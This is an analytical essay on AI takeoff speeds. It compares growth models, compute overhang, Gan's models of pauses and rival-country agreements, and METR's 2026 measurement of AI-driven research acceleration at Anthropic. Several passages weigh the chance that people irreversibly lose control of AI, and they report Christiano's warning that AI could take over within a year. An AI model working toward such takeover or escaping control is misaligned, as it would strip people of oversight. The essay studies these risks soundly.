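The largest gains also come late, in runs where AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce. Sytsma's figures for these runs' lead in yearly growth by 2045 range from 15 to 30 percentage points. Productivity growth in these runs first falls below its 2025 level, reaching a low around 2040, because new ideas get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows.

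Sytsma also assumes that developers have solved safety and control. The 3.8 points are therefore an estimate of what autonomous AI would add if it worked as intended, with no allowance for accidents, unemployment or political resistance. A society that paused after a serious accident would have a slower takeoff than any of these averages imply.

### The case for and against growth above 30% a year

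Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world product is more than 30% above its previous peak, which excludes a rapid recovery from a disaster. One of their three arguments that AI could cause explosive growth is the feedback between output, workers and ideas in Erdil's equation. Another is the large one-off gain from automating most tasks within a few years, even if some weak links remain.

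The remaining argument does not depend on new technology. If AI uses about as much computation as a central estimate for the human brain, the hardware and electricity for one AI worker would have cost around $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that invested 20% of its output could then expand its workforce fast enough to grow by 30% a year. But estimates of the brain's computation vary widely. If the true figure is ten times higher, the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would offset the tenfold increase in a little over eight years.

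They also consider nine objections.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The gains from AI make lasting worldwide limits hard to maintain | Unlikely |
| Shortages of land, energy or machinery | Output could grow about a hundredfold first | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | A takeoff of 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible | Unlikely |
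| AI that firms can't trust | People would have to keep about a quarter of tasks, with little substitution between tasks | Unlikely |
| Growth that official statistics miss | Past errors have been small | Unlikely |
| Research that is harder than expected | More AI workers could raise output without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| A preference for human work, as in chess tournaments | It probably applies to only 5 to 10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
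| No acceleration from earlier technologies | None of them could replace workers in general | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits | They are too distant to matter this century | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. No single one of the nine objections is likely to succeed, but the chance that at least one does is much higher. Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "very unlikely" means 5%. If the objections were independent, the chance that all nine fail would be only 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are related, since AI clever enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others, which makes it more likely that all nine fail.

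They ask whether growth passes 30% at any time this century. An obstacle that doesn't prevent this can still add decades to a takeoff. Slow automation is the clearest case. They don't expect it to prevent explosive growth, but their slowest plausible takeoff is more than ten times as long as Davidson's median.

### What current growth figures can reveal

US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity and computers. If AI accounted for half a percentage point of the 3.1% world growth projected for 2026, the fixed-proportion example implies that it would be automating about 0.5% of tasks a year, which is far below the pace of an economic takeoff.

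Investment has changed much more, with spending on AI hardware and data centres doubling to 1.4% of US GDP. This spending can raise measured growth before AI makes anyone more productive, because a new data centre counts towards GDP when it is built, even if customers never use it. Imported chips offset part of the effect. Output per hour worked is a better sign that AI is changing how people work, but a building boom can raise it too, and in Sytsma's fastest-growing runs a broader measure of productivity growth falls for years before it surges.

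None of these figures can rule out a takeoff inside a laboratory. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was less than 0.1% of world product in August 2026. If either company's research suddenly became ten times as fast, national statistics would barely change until it sold the results or bought far more hardware. Investment should therefore rise before output, as in *GATE*, where the planner spends heavily on chips years before AI has produced much. But real investors lack the planner's foresight, so a spending boom shows only what they expect AI to do.

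## Why some models link early deployment with fast takeoff and others with slow

The models disagree about whether a later AGI would bring a faster takeoff. In Erdil's equation it would, because a larger world economy can put more resources into AI from the first day. In Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model, later arrival usually goes with a slower takeoff. Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one: what a forecaster can infer from an arrival date about how hard AI is to improve, and what would happen if someone delayed the same technology.

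### Two models in which early goes with fast

Davidson's median guess is that training AGI would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Some forecasters expect it to take far fewer, so he repeated his simulation with a median of 10^31. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives his own odds for both cases, adjusted for things the model leaves out. The durations below run from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks, his main measure.

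| | Median requirement of 10^36 | Median requirement of 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of full automation | Early 2043 | Late 2033 |
| Median simulated takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 90th percentile of simulated takeoff | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Davidson's odds of a takeoff under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Takeoff is shorter if AGI is easier to build, partly because training compute has to grow less to get from 20% automation to 100%. Davidson thought that a training run of 10^27 operations would not be enough to automate 20% of tasks. The compute gap between 20% and 100% automation could therefore be almost a billionfold if AGI takes 10^36 operations, but it must be less than 10,000-fold if AGI takes 10^31.

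Developers would also cross the gap faster if AGI is easy. In 2023 the largest training run used such a small share of the world's AI chips that Davidson thought the share could grow a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. He expected this room for growth to shrink to between tenfold and a hundredfold by 2030. If AGI is easy, AI reaches the 20% level while much of the room remains, and a developer can cross a good part of the gap just by using more of the existing chips. If AGI is hard, developers use up the room before takeoff begins and then have to wait for better chips and algorithms. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years from his model unless AGI required at least 10^38 operations.

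The association is weaker when takeoff is measured by the automation of software and chip research instead of the whole economy. By that measure, the lower requirement shortens the median takeoff only from 4.3 years to 3.7, and it slightly lengthens the 10th percentile, from 1.6 years to 1.7.

The AI Futures Project found a similar pattern, but measured how strongly progress accelerates rather than how long takeoff lasts. In 17% of all its simulations, better research taste alone would accelerate progress at least as sharply as the AI 2027 forecast assumed at its median. That share rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, though most of these still accelerate less than AI 2027 assumed.

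Some parameters in the AI Futures Model increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder, so they make AI arrive earlier and then improve faster. The modellers also assumed that if AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste probably does too. Davidson made a similar assumption when he linked a low AGI requirement to a small gap and fast-growing investment. These assumptions are reasonable, but they build part of the association between early deployment and fast takeoff into both models. Someone who doubts them should expect a weaker association.

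Davidson's model also contains an effect in the opposite direction. If the requirement for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap means that the 20% level needs less computation, so AI starts helping with research sooner. Takeoff then lasts longer, but AGI arrives earlier. When Davidson experimented with the model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three years. So people who agree on how much computation AGI needs can reasonably link early AGI with slow takeoff. Overall, early AGI is still associated with fast takeoff because people are so uncertain about how much computation AGI needs.

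### What a date reveals and what a delay causes

Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve. If it is easy, AGI arrives in 2030 and takeoff lasts one year. If it is hard, AGI arrives in 2050 and takeoff lasts six years. Governments can postpone AGI by ten years in either case. Economic growth during the delay shortens takeoff by 14%, as in Erdil's formula with 3% growth and B at 0.5.

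| | No delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to improve | AGI in 2030, takeoff of 1 year | AGI in 2040, takeoff of 0.86 years |
| AI is hard to improve | AGI in 2050, takeoff of 6 years | AGI in 2060, takeoff of 5.2 years |

Delaying AGI shortens takeoff in both worlds. But takeoff lasts a year or less in the two cases with earlier AGI dates and more than five years in the two with later dates, so across all four cases, later AGI tends to go with slower takeoff. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

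In this example, a forecaster initially expects takeoff to last 3.5 years on average. If 2030 passes without AGI and no government has intervened, AI must be hard to improve, and the forecast should rise to six years. If a treaty prevents AGI from arriving in 2030, the delay is not evidence about how hard AI is to improve, and the forecast should fall to 3.0 years.

Even the exact date of AGI can be a poor guide to the length of takeoff if we don't know why AGI arrives then. A 20-year delay in the easy world would put AGI in 2050, the same year as in the hard world, but takeoff would last about nine months, an eighth as long.

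In the published models, the length of takeoff seems to depend more on what the deployment date implies about the requirement for AGI than on the effects of the delay itself. Lowering that requirement in Davidson's simulation brings AGI forward by nine and a half years and shortens the median takeoff by 41%. Under Erdil's formula, losing nine and a half years of economic growth would lengthen takeoff by about 15%. The comparison is rough because the two models use different milestones.

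Erdil stated his rule as advice to forecasters, and the formula supports it if only the size of the economy changes, but people rarely change their forecasts for that reason. The AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that with the new data his model gives median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Someone who expects AGI sooner because of such evidence should usually expect a faster takeoff too. A government deciding whether to postpone AGI instead needs an estimate of how the delay itself would affect takeoff.

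### Chips that accumulate while AGI is late

Erdil's formula gives a small effect because the world economy grows slowly, but a company's computing power can grow much faster. If that computing power doubles every six months and researchers take a year longer to find the last algorithm they need for AGI, the company can run four times as many copies of the AGI from the first day. People who worry about this call the extra computing power a compute overhang.

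In a 2023 essay about its plans, OpenAI used the argument to support developing AGI early. It described short timelines and a slow takeoff as the safest combination, partly because an earlier AGI would have less spare computing power available. It also thought short timelines might make coordination easier, and a slow takeoff would give people more time to learn how to make AI safe.

Kokotajlo has a similar doubt about the AI Futures Model, which he helped build. Part of him thinks that if AGI comes late, takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated. He adds that the first methods to succeed would probably use that computing power inefficiently, so AI researchers could then make large gains quickly by finding ways to do the same thing with less of it. He had not settled the question.

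By Davidson's figures, the effect could be large. He estimates that with a requirement of 10^36 operations, developers would have enough computing power to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time they trained the first one. If the number of copies falls in proportion to the requirement, a requirement of 10^31 would allow about 100 million, and 10^28 about 100,000. Tens of thousands of people already work on software for leading AI systems, so 100,000 AGIs might not make a dramatic difference. Davidson warns that with a requirement below 10^28, there may be too few AGIs to speed up research significantly.

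If AGI is hard to build, it could therefore arrive late, with a slow takeoff from 20% to 100% automation and a very fast one from there to superintelligence. Davidson measures takeoff up to about the point where Erdil starts measuring, so part of their disagreement may disappear once both measure the same period.

One objection to the argument for hurrying is that a large stock of chips may not include many unused ones. If developers put new chips to work as they buy them, a late AGI will start with more computing power but less room for a sudden increase. In Davidson's estimate, the room for larger training runs shrinks over time for this reason.

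The growth in AI investment since 2023 shows that AI companies have kept buying chips freely. OpenAI's argument would have been more persuasive if the company had also tried to slow this growth. Buying fewer chips would reduce the overhang at any given date, whereas building AGI sooner reduces it only if the rush doesn't lead companies to buy more chips.

How many chips accumulate also depends on demand. In Davidson's model, investment in chip research grows by about 4% a year until AI's economic potential becomes clear, and by about 17% a year afterwards. If AI stopped improving or governments kept companies from selling it, investors would have less reason to pay for more hardware. At *GATE*'s depreciation rate, existing chips would keep only about a third of their value after three years without new purchases.

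In the AI Futures Model, delay has the opposite effect. Delaying the Automated Coder (AC) lengthened takeoff, mainly because computing power was growing more slowly by then. In Erdil's model, the growth rate depends on the size of the stock of resources. In the AI Futures Model, improvements get harder to find, so progress also depends on how quickly the stock is growing. Separating the two questions therefore doesn't resolve the whole conflict, because the models also give different effects for delay.

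Delay also gives safety researchers more time, so it may make the outcome safer even if it makes takeoff faster. How much safer depends on how the delay works and what people do with the extra computing power.

### Pausing one company

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a deliberate slowdown at a single AI company during the period from AC to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). It assumes this period would last 18 months at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

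Gan represents capability by an index F, which rises from 0 at AC to 1 at TED-AI:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

K is the company's computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) measures how much the company's own AI speeds up that research. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at TED-AI as at AC. Computing power doubles every six months, but research speed grows only with its square root, so four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast.

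At full speed, the company spends half its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Progress is slow at first, and the company covers the second half of the capability range in only the last three months.

Suppose the company pauses capability research for a year at AC while its computing power keeps growing. When it restarts, it has four times as much computing power and can do research twice as fast. Solving the equation gives 11.2 months of development after the pause instead of 18, and the second half of the capability range takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9. The next table compares this with other rules. If computing power grows less during the pause, it goes back to doubling every six months afterwards.

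| Rule | Months spent on development | Months from AC to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 18 |
| 12-month pause; computing power quadruples | 11.2 | 23.2 |
| 12-month pause; computing power doubles | 14.4 | 26.4 |
| 12-month pause; computing power stays the same | 18 | 30 |
| 12-month pause; computing power quadruples, but the research share falls from 50% to 12.5% | 18 | 30 |
| No pause; research share of 7.7% throughout | 30 | 30 |

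The pause shortens takeoff only if the paused time isn't counted. Development from AC to TED-AI takes 38% less time, but the whole period, including the pause, is 29% longer. The company reaches TED-AI 5.2 months late, so it recovers more than half of the lost year.

This catch-up doesn't happen if the company spends a smaller share of its computing power on capability research after the pause. With four times the computing power, it needs only 12.5% to repeat the original path at the original speed, and it can use the rest for safety research or for customers. So an overhang doesn't have to cause a fast restart if regulators can still limit capability research when the pause ends. That could be difficult because, as the paper acknowledges, safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research.

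The last row of the table represents a continuous limit on computing power for research. The AI Futures Project has proposed reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%. Gan sets the safety share at 25% and the capability research share at 7.7%, which slows every stage of development. A continuous limit therefore produces a slower takeoff, unlike a pause followed by unrestricted research, which produces a later but faster one.

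### How a faster restart affects the risk

The paper separates the danger of using an AI system from the danger of training a more capable one. The danger from use builds up every month, while the danger from training depends on how large the step in capability is, not on how quickly the company takes it. If the company moves at full speed, the two together give a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI before the company reaches TED-AI.

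Even if safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at AC lowers this probability by 4.7 percentage points, because the company waits with a relatively weak system and then spends less time with the dangerous ones. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability, because the system in use during the pause is already too dangerous. Under the same assumption about safety research, the continuous limit raises it by 5.4 points, since the company spends longer at every level of capability.

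The benefit of a fast restart depends on the assumption that speed doesn't make each step more dangerous. If developers make more mistakes when they hurry, or have less time to notice them, a faster restart could increase the risk. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project has warned that takeoff could be very fast after an international agreement ends if chips went unused while it was in force.

Useful safety research changes the results much more than the faster restart does. In the main scenario, each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. If the company pauses for a year at AC, uses the freed computing power for safety research, and then repeats the original development path, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

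Gan chose the 8.3% figure, which nobody has measured, to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits could reduce the probability from 75% to about 40%. The 75% is also a judgment, and the paper cites much lower forecasts. The calculation is therefore better evidence about how the parts of the problem relate to each other than about the actual risk. It does show that a shorter takeoff after a delay need not be more dangerous.

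The paper also assumes that safety lessons from early systems apply fully to later ones. If half of that knowledge became obsolete by TED-AI, and safety research became three times as productive over the same period, the best time to start the pause would move from month 0 to month 9.2. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 27% instead of 15%.

### A pause between rivals

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same 18-month takeoff to study two competing countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

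Under an agreement, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research. They keep accumulating chips, so the longer the agreement lasts, the faster either could advance by cheating. A follower that cheats from the start takes 12 months to catch the paused leader, compared with 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 if it waits two. The visible gap in capability stays the same while the agreement holds, but the leader has less and less time to detect the cheating and respond.

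A shorter response time requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In the paper's main example, this happens after month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months. The result depends heavily on the costs and benefits Gan chose. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until at least month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

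The agreement's effect on risk depends on what happens after one country reaches TED-AI. A two-year pause lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to reach it can end the danger from the other's AI. If the second country also reaches TED-AI, with its weaker safety research, the probability after the same pause is 79%.

The assumption that takeoff lasts 18 months has little effect on how long the agreement can last. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's published medians for the same period range from 9 to 18 months, with 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 36-month takeoff, the agreement remains workable until month 19.1 instead of 18.9. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement remains workable only until month 10.9.

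Both papers assume that computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever rules governments adopt. But a pause might discourage investors from buying chips, or encourage each country to stockpile them in case the agreement fails. If the agreement also froze the stock of chips, a country that cheated late in the pause would advance no faster than one that cheated early, and neither country would have more chips when the pause ended than when it began.

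## Updating the distribution on measured acceleration

Once someone measures how much AI is speeding up AI research, a forecaster can compare the figure with the simulated takeoffs and drop those that don't fit. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided such a figure, and several forecasters moved their predicted dates for automated AI research earlier, to 2027. The figure is much weaker evidence about how long takeoff would last than about when AI research will be automated.

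### Filtering simulated paths

Each run of a takeoff model produces a path, an imagined history from the present to superintelligence (ASI). The nine paths below are made up. The speed-up is the pace of AI progress divided by what it would be without AI's help. Takeoff is the period from the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to ASI.

| Path | Speed-up, May 2026 | Speed-up, November 2026 | SAR | SAR to ASI |
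|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2036 | 5 years |
| B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2033 | 1 year |
| C | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2034 | 8 years |
| D | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2031 | 2 years |
| E | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2030 | 3 years |
| F | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2029 | 6 years |
| G | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2027 | 6 months |
| H | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2028 | 2 years |
| I | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2029 | 4 years |

Across all nine, the median SAR date is 2030 and the median takeoff lasts three years. If someone measures a speed-up of 1.7, give or take 0.1, in November 2026, only G, H and I fit that measurement. Their median SAR date is 2028 and their median takeoff lasts two years.

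If the measurement is less certain than that, giving poorly matching paths less weight is better than discarding them. If E and F count a quarter as much as G, H and I, the medians stay the same, but the chance of a takeoff longer than five years rises from zero to 7%.

The filter shortens takeoff here only because a large speed-up in 2026 goes with short takeoffs in this set. If F and G swapped durations, the same filter would lengthen the median takeoff from three years to four, and the median SAR date would still move to 2028. Nobody in the example has observed takeoff itself, so any inference about its duration from the measurement depends on the model's assumptions about how the speed-up and duration are related.

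### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

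Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The ratio also exaggerates the acceleration if Anthropic progressed unusually slowly in the earlier period.

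When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these internal models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise continued at the old rate. With public models alone, someone could argue for that explanation. A single jump would be poor evidence of a takeoff, since it need not lead to another.

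Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

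METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can't check this evidence, and much of it had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Anyone who uses the twofold figure is therefore relying heavily on METR's judgment.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two, but Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate only just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Since the two worked from much of the same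 data, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### The AI Futures Project's response

To compare METR's result with a takeoff model, forecasters need the part of the acceleration that AI caused. A pace of 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, or about 0.7, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues also arrived at 1.7. The same arithmetic gives very different answers for METR's other estimates.

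| METR's estimate of the pace | Relative to the earlier rate | AI-driven speed-up if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| All developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 2.5 |

In August, Lifland and colleagues had moved their dates only slightly earlier. Even in Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4%. A speed-up of 1.3 would have been much less surprising. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

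The forecasters then filtered the paths of the AI Futures Model and compared the result with several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Forecast date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping paths with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
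| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The five methods agree fairly well, but most of them depend on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The filtered model gives the earliest date because it allows for further automation to speed up research, and because in its median surviving path, AI was by September 2026 already as good as a median human researcher at choosing experiments.

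When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast dates moved later, even though a higher speed-up in May means AI was helping sooner. A path already at 1.2 in May needed a smaller rise to reach 1.7 by November, so its speed-up is growing more slowly than in a typical path that passed the first filter.

To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose the speed-up's excess over 1 multiplies by the same factor every six months. The calculation uses the excess because a speed-up of 1 means no help from AI.

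| Speed-up in May 2026 | Growth in the excess from May to November | Progress reaches ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7-fold | July 2027 |
| 1.2 | 3.5-fold | November 2027 |
| 1.3 | 2.3-fold | May 2028 |

Raising the May figure by 0.1 delays the result by four to six months, and estimates from that spring were far too imprecise to distinguish a difference that small. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed, with low confidence, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers by a factor of about 1.55, while the reported figure was 4.

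The forecasters combined all of this with other evidence to reach their final judgments. They all now expect SAR in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Their forecasts had been moving earlier all year, though less sharply. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder (AC) had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

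### When few paths survive

If fewer than 4% of paths match, a run of 10,000 leaves fewer than 400. If only a tenth of those also match the May value, fewer than 40 remain, and the 10th percentile depends on about four of them. Drawing more paths solves this problem but leaves three others.

The measured speed-up of 1.7 may be wrong, and a surprising measurement is more likely to be wrong than an expected one. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the speed-up is a bell curve centred on 1.25, with a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.3. Combining the two gives a best estimate of about 1.44. A filter that keeps only the paths near 1.7 instead treats the measurement as nearly exact. METR's redacted evidence may justify a smaller error than 0.3, but outsiders can't tell.

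Paths can also match the measurement for the wrong reason. In the median surviving path of the AI Futures Model, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. But METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of this. These don't strictly contradict each other, because AI could choose good experiments without being able to run a project. Still, if the real speed-up came mostly from faster coding and more experiments, these paths start with AI that is better at research than real AI was, and their SAR dates are too early.

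The model itself may also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 90% chance of being right and a rival model 10%. If the observed speed-up had a 4% chance under the first model and a 40% chance under the rival, the rival now has a 53% chance of being right. Filtering the first model's paths ignores this shift and puts all the weight on the paths in that model that fit the observation. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model, considering both different parameter values and structural changes, but reached no strong conclusions.

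February 2027 is what one model implies if AI's speed-up really was 1.7. The forecasters were right to check that date against simpler methods, but none of this means they should have ignored the measurement.

### What changes for duration

The November forecasts are mostly about dates, but they also imply something about duration. TED-AI can do everything SAR can, so it can't arrive before SAR. If neither existed in November 2026 and TED-AI arrives before 2028, the step from SAR to TED-AI takes less than 14 months. A forecaster who gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 must therefore give at least a 50% chance to a step that short.

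This isn't necessarily a faster takeoff than the same group forecast before. Gan gives the AI Futures Project's published medians for the longer step from AC to TED-AI as 9 to 18 months. Someone with those medians could adopt the new dates without changing their estimate of duration.

METR's measurement is only indirect evidence about the parameters that control what happens after SAR. One is the returns to research, which determine whether each doubling of software efficiency comes faster than the last when AI does all the work. METR observed a company where people still directed the research and the supply of chips was growing. The pace could double under those conditions whether the returns were above or below 1. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That finding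 is relevant, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

In the AI Futures Model, early automation is correlated with fast takeoff, so filtering for a large speed-up should make the estimated takeoff shorter as well as earlier. A forecaster who doubts that correlation has a good reason to change the estimated date a lot and the duration only a little.

The measurement has even less to do with an economic takeoff. In February, Cotra (2026) suspected in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't refute that view.

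### Extrapolating from a doubled pace

The day after METR published, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that a doubled pace is a bigger deal than it sounds, because AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her argument has three steps:

1. **From overall progress to software.** AI gets better through more training compute and through better software. If training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. If software normally supplies half to two thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
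2. **From software to labour.** Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to sustain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about 10 times.

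A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days of work in one day, which is more valuable than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

That agreement is weaker than it looks. The staff figure came from informal emoji polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. The calculation is also sensitive to its inputs. If AI sped up software progress by a factor of only 1.3, the second step would give a labour speed-up of 1.7.

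Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. Better AI speeds up researchers more, so they produce the next improvement sooner. A simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, gives superintelligence within a year.

Progress over the next year depends on whether the pace keeps rising. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the year brings two years of progress at the old rate. If it starts there and doubles every six months, the year brings 4.3 years of progress, and if it doubles every three months, 10.8. METR's main estimate is an average since October 2025, so it doesn't show how fast the pace was rising at the end of that period.

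Davidson's toy model, as Lifland and colleagues describe it, also predicts superintelligence in around a year, but only if a software intelligence explosion happens. The model is therefore more useful for estimating how short a takeoff could be than how likely a short one is. Someone who thinks the explosion has a 50% chance of happening, and reads "around a year" as a median, should put about a 25% chance on superintelligence within a year by this route.

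Paul Christiano has also become more worried. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said in November that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. His warning is about a possible loss of control, so it can't be converted into a median takeoff length. His 2018 test also doesn't track loss of control. With the world economy growing at about 3% a year, a takeover in 2027 would come long before world product had doubled within a four-year period.

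### Reasons for doubt

Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but may have gone too far. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why one report should change so many minds when the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. A forecaster who already believed that figure had much less reason to update in November.

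METR's result covers well-specified tasks that someone can grade. AI may improve quickly on those and more slowly at deciding which research is worth doing, in which case the slower skill would limit the takeoff. Better measurements may also be hard to get. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show which is better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

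The lower estimate for all developers is another reason for caution. Anthropic might be accelerating more than its rivals because it has better internal models or uses them more effectively. In that case, its figures are the right ones for the AI Futures Model, which simulates the leading company. But Anthropic's increase might also be due more to hiring, or to a slow period before it, than METR thinks. A forecaster unsure which explanation is right should keep some probability on paths with a speed-up of about 1.3, which METR's all-developer estimate implies.
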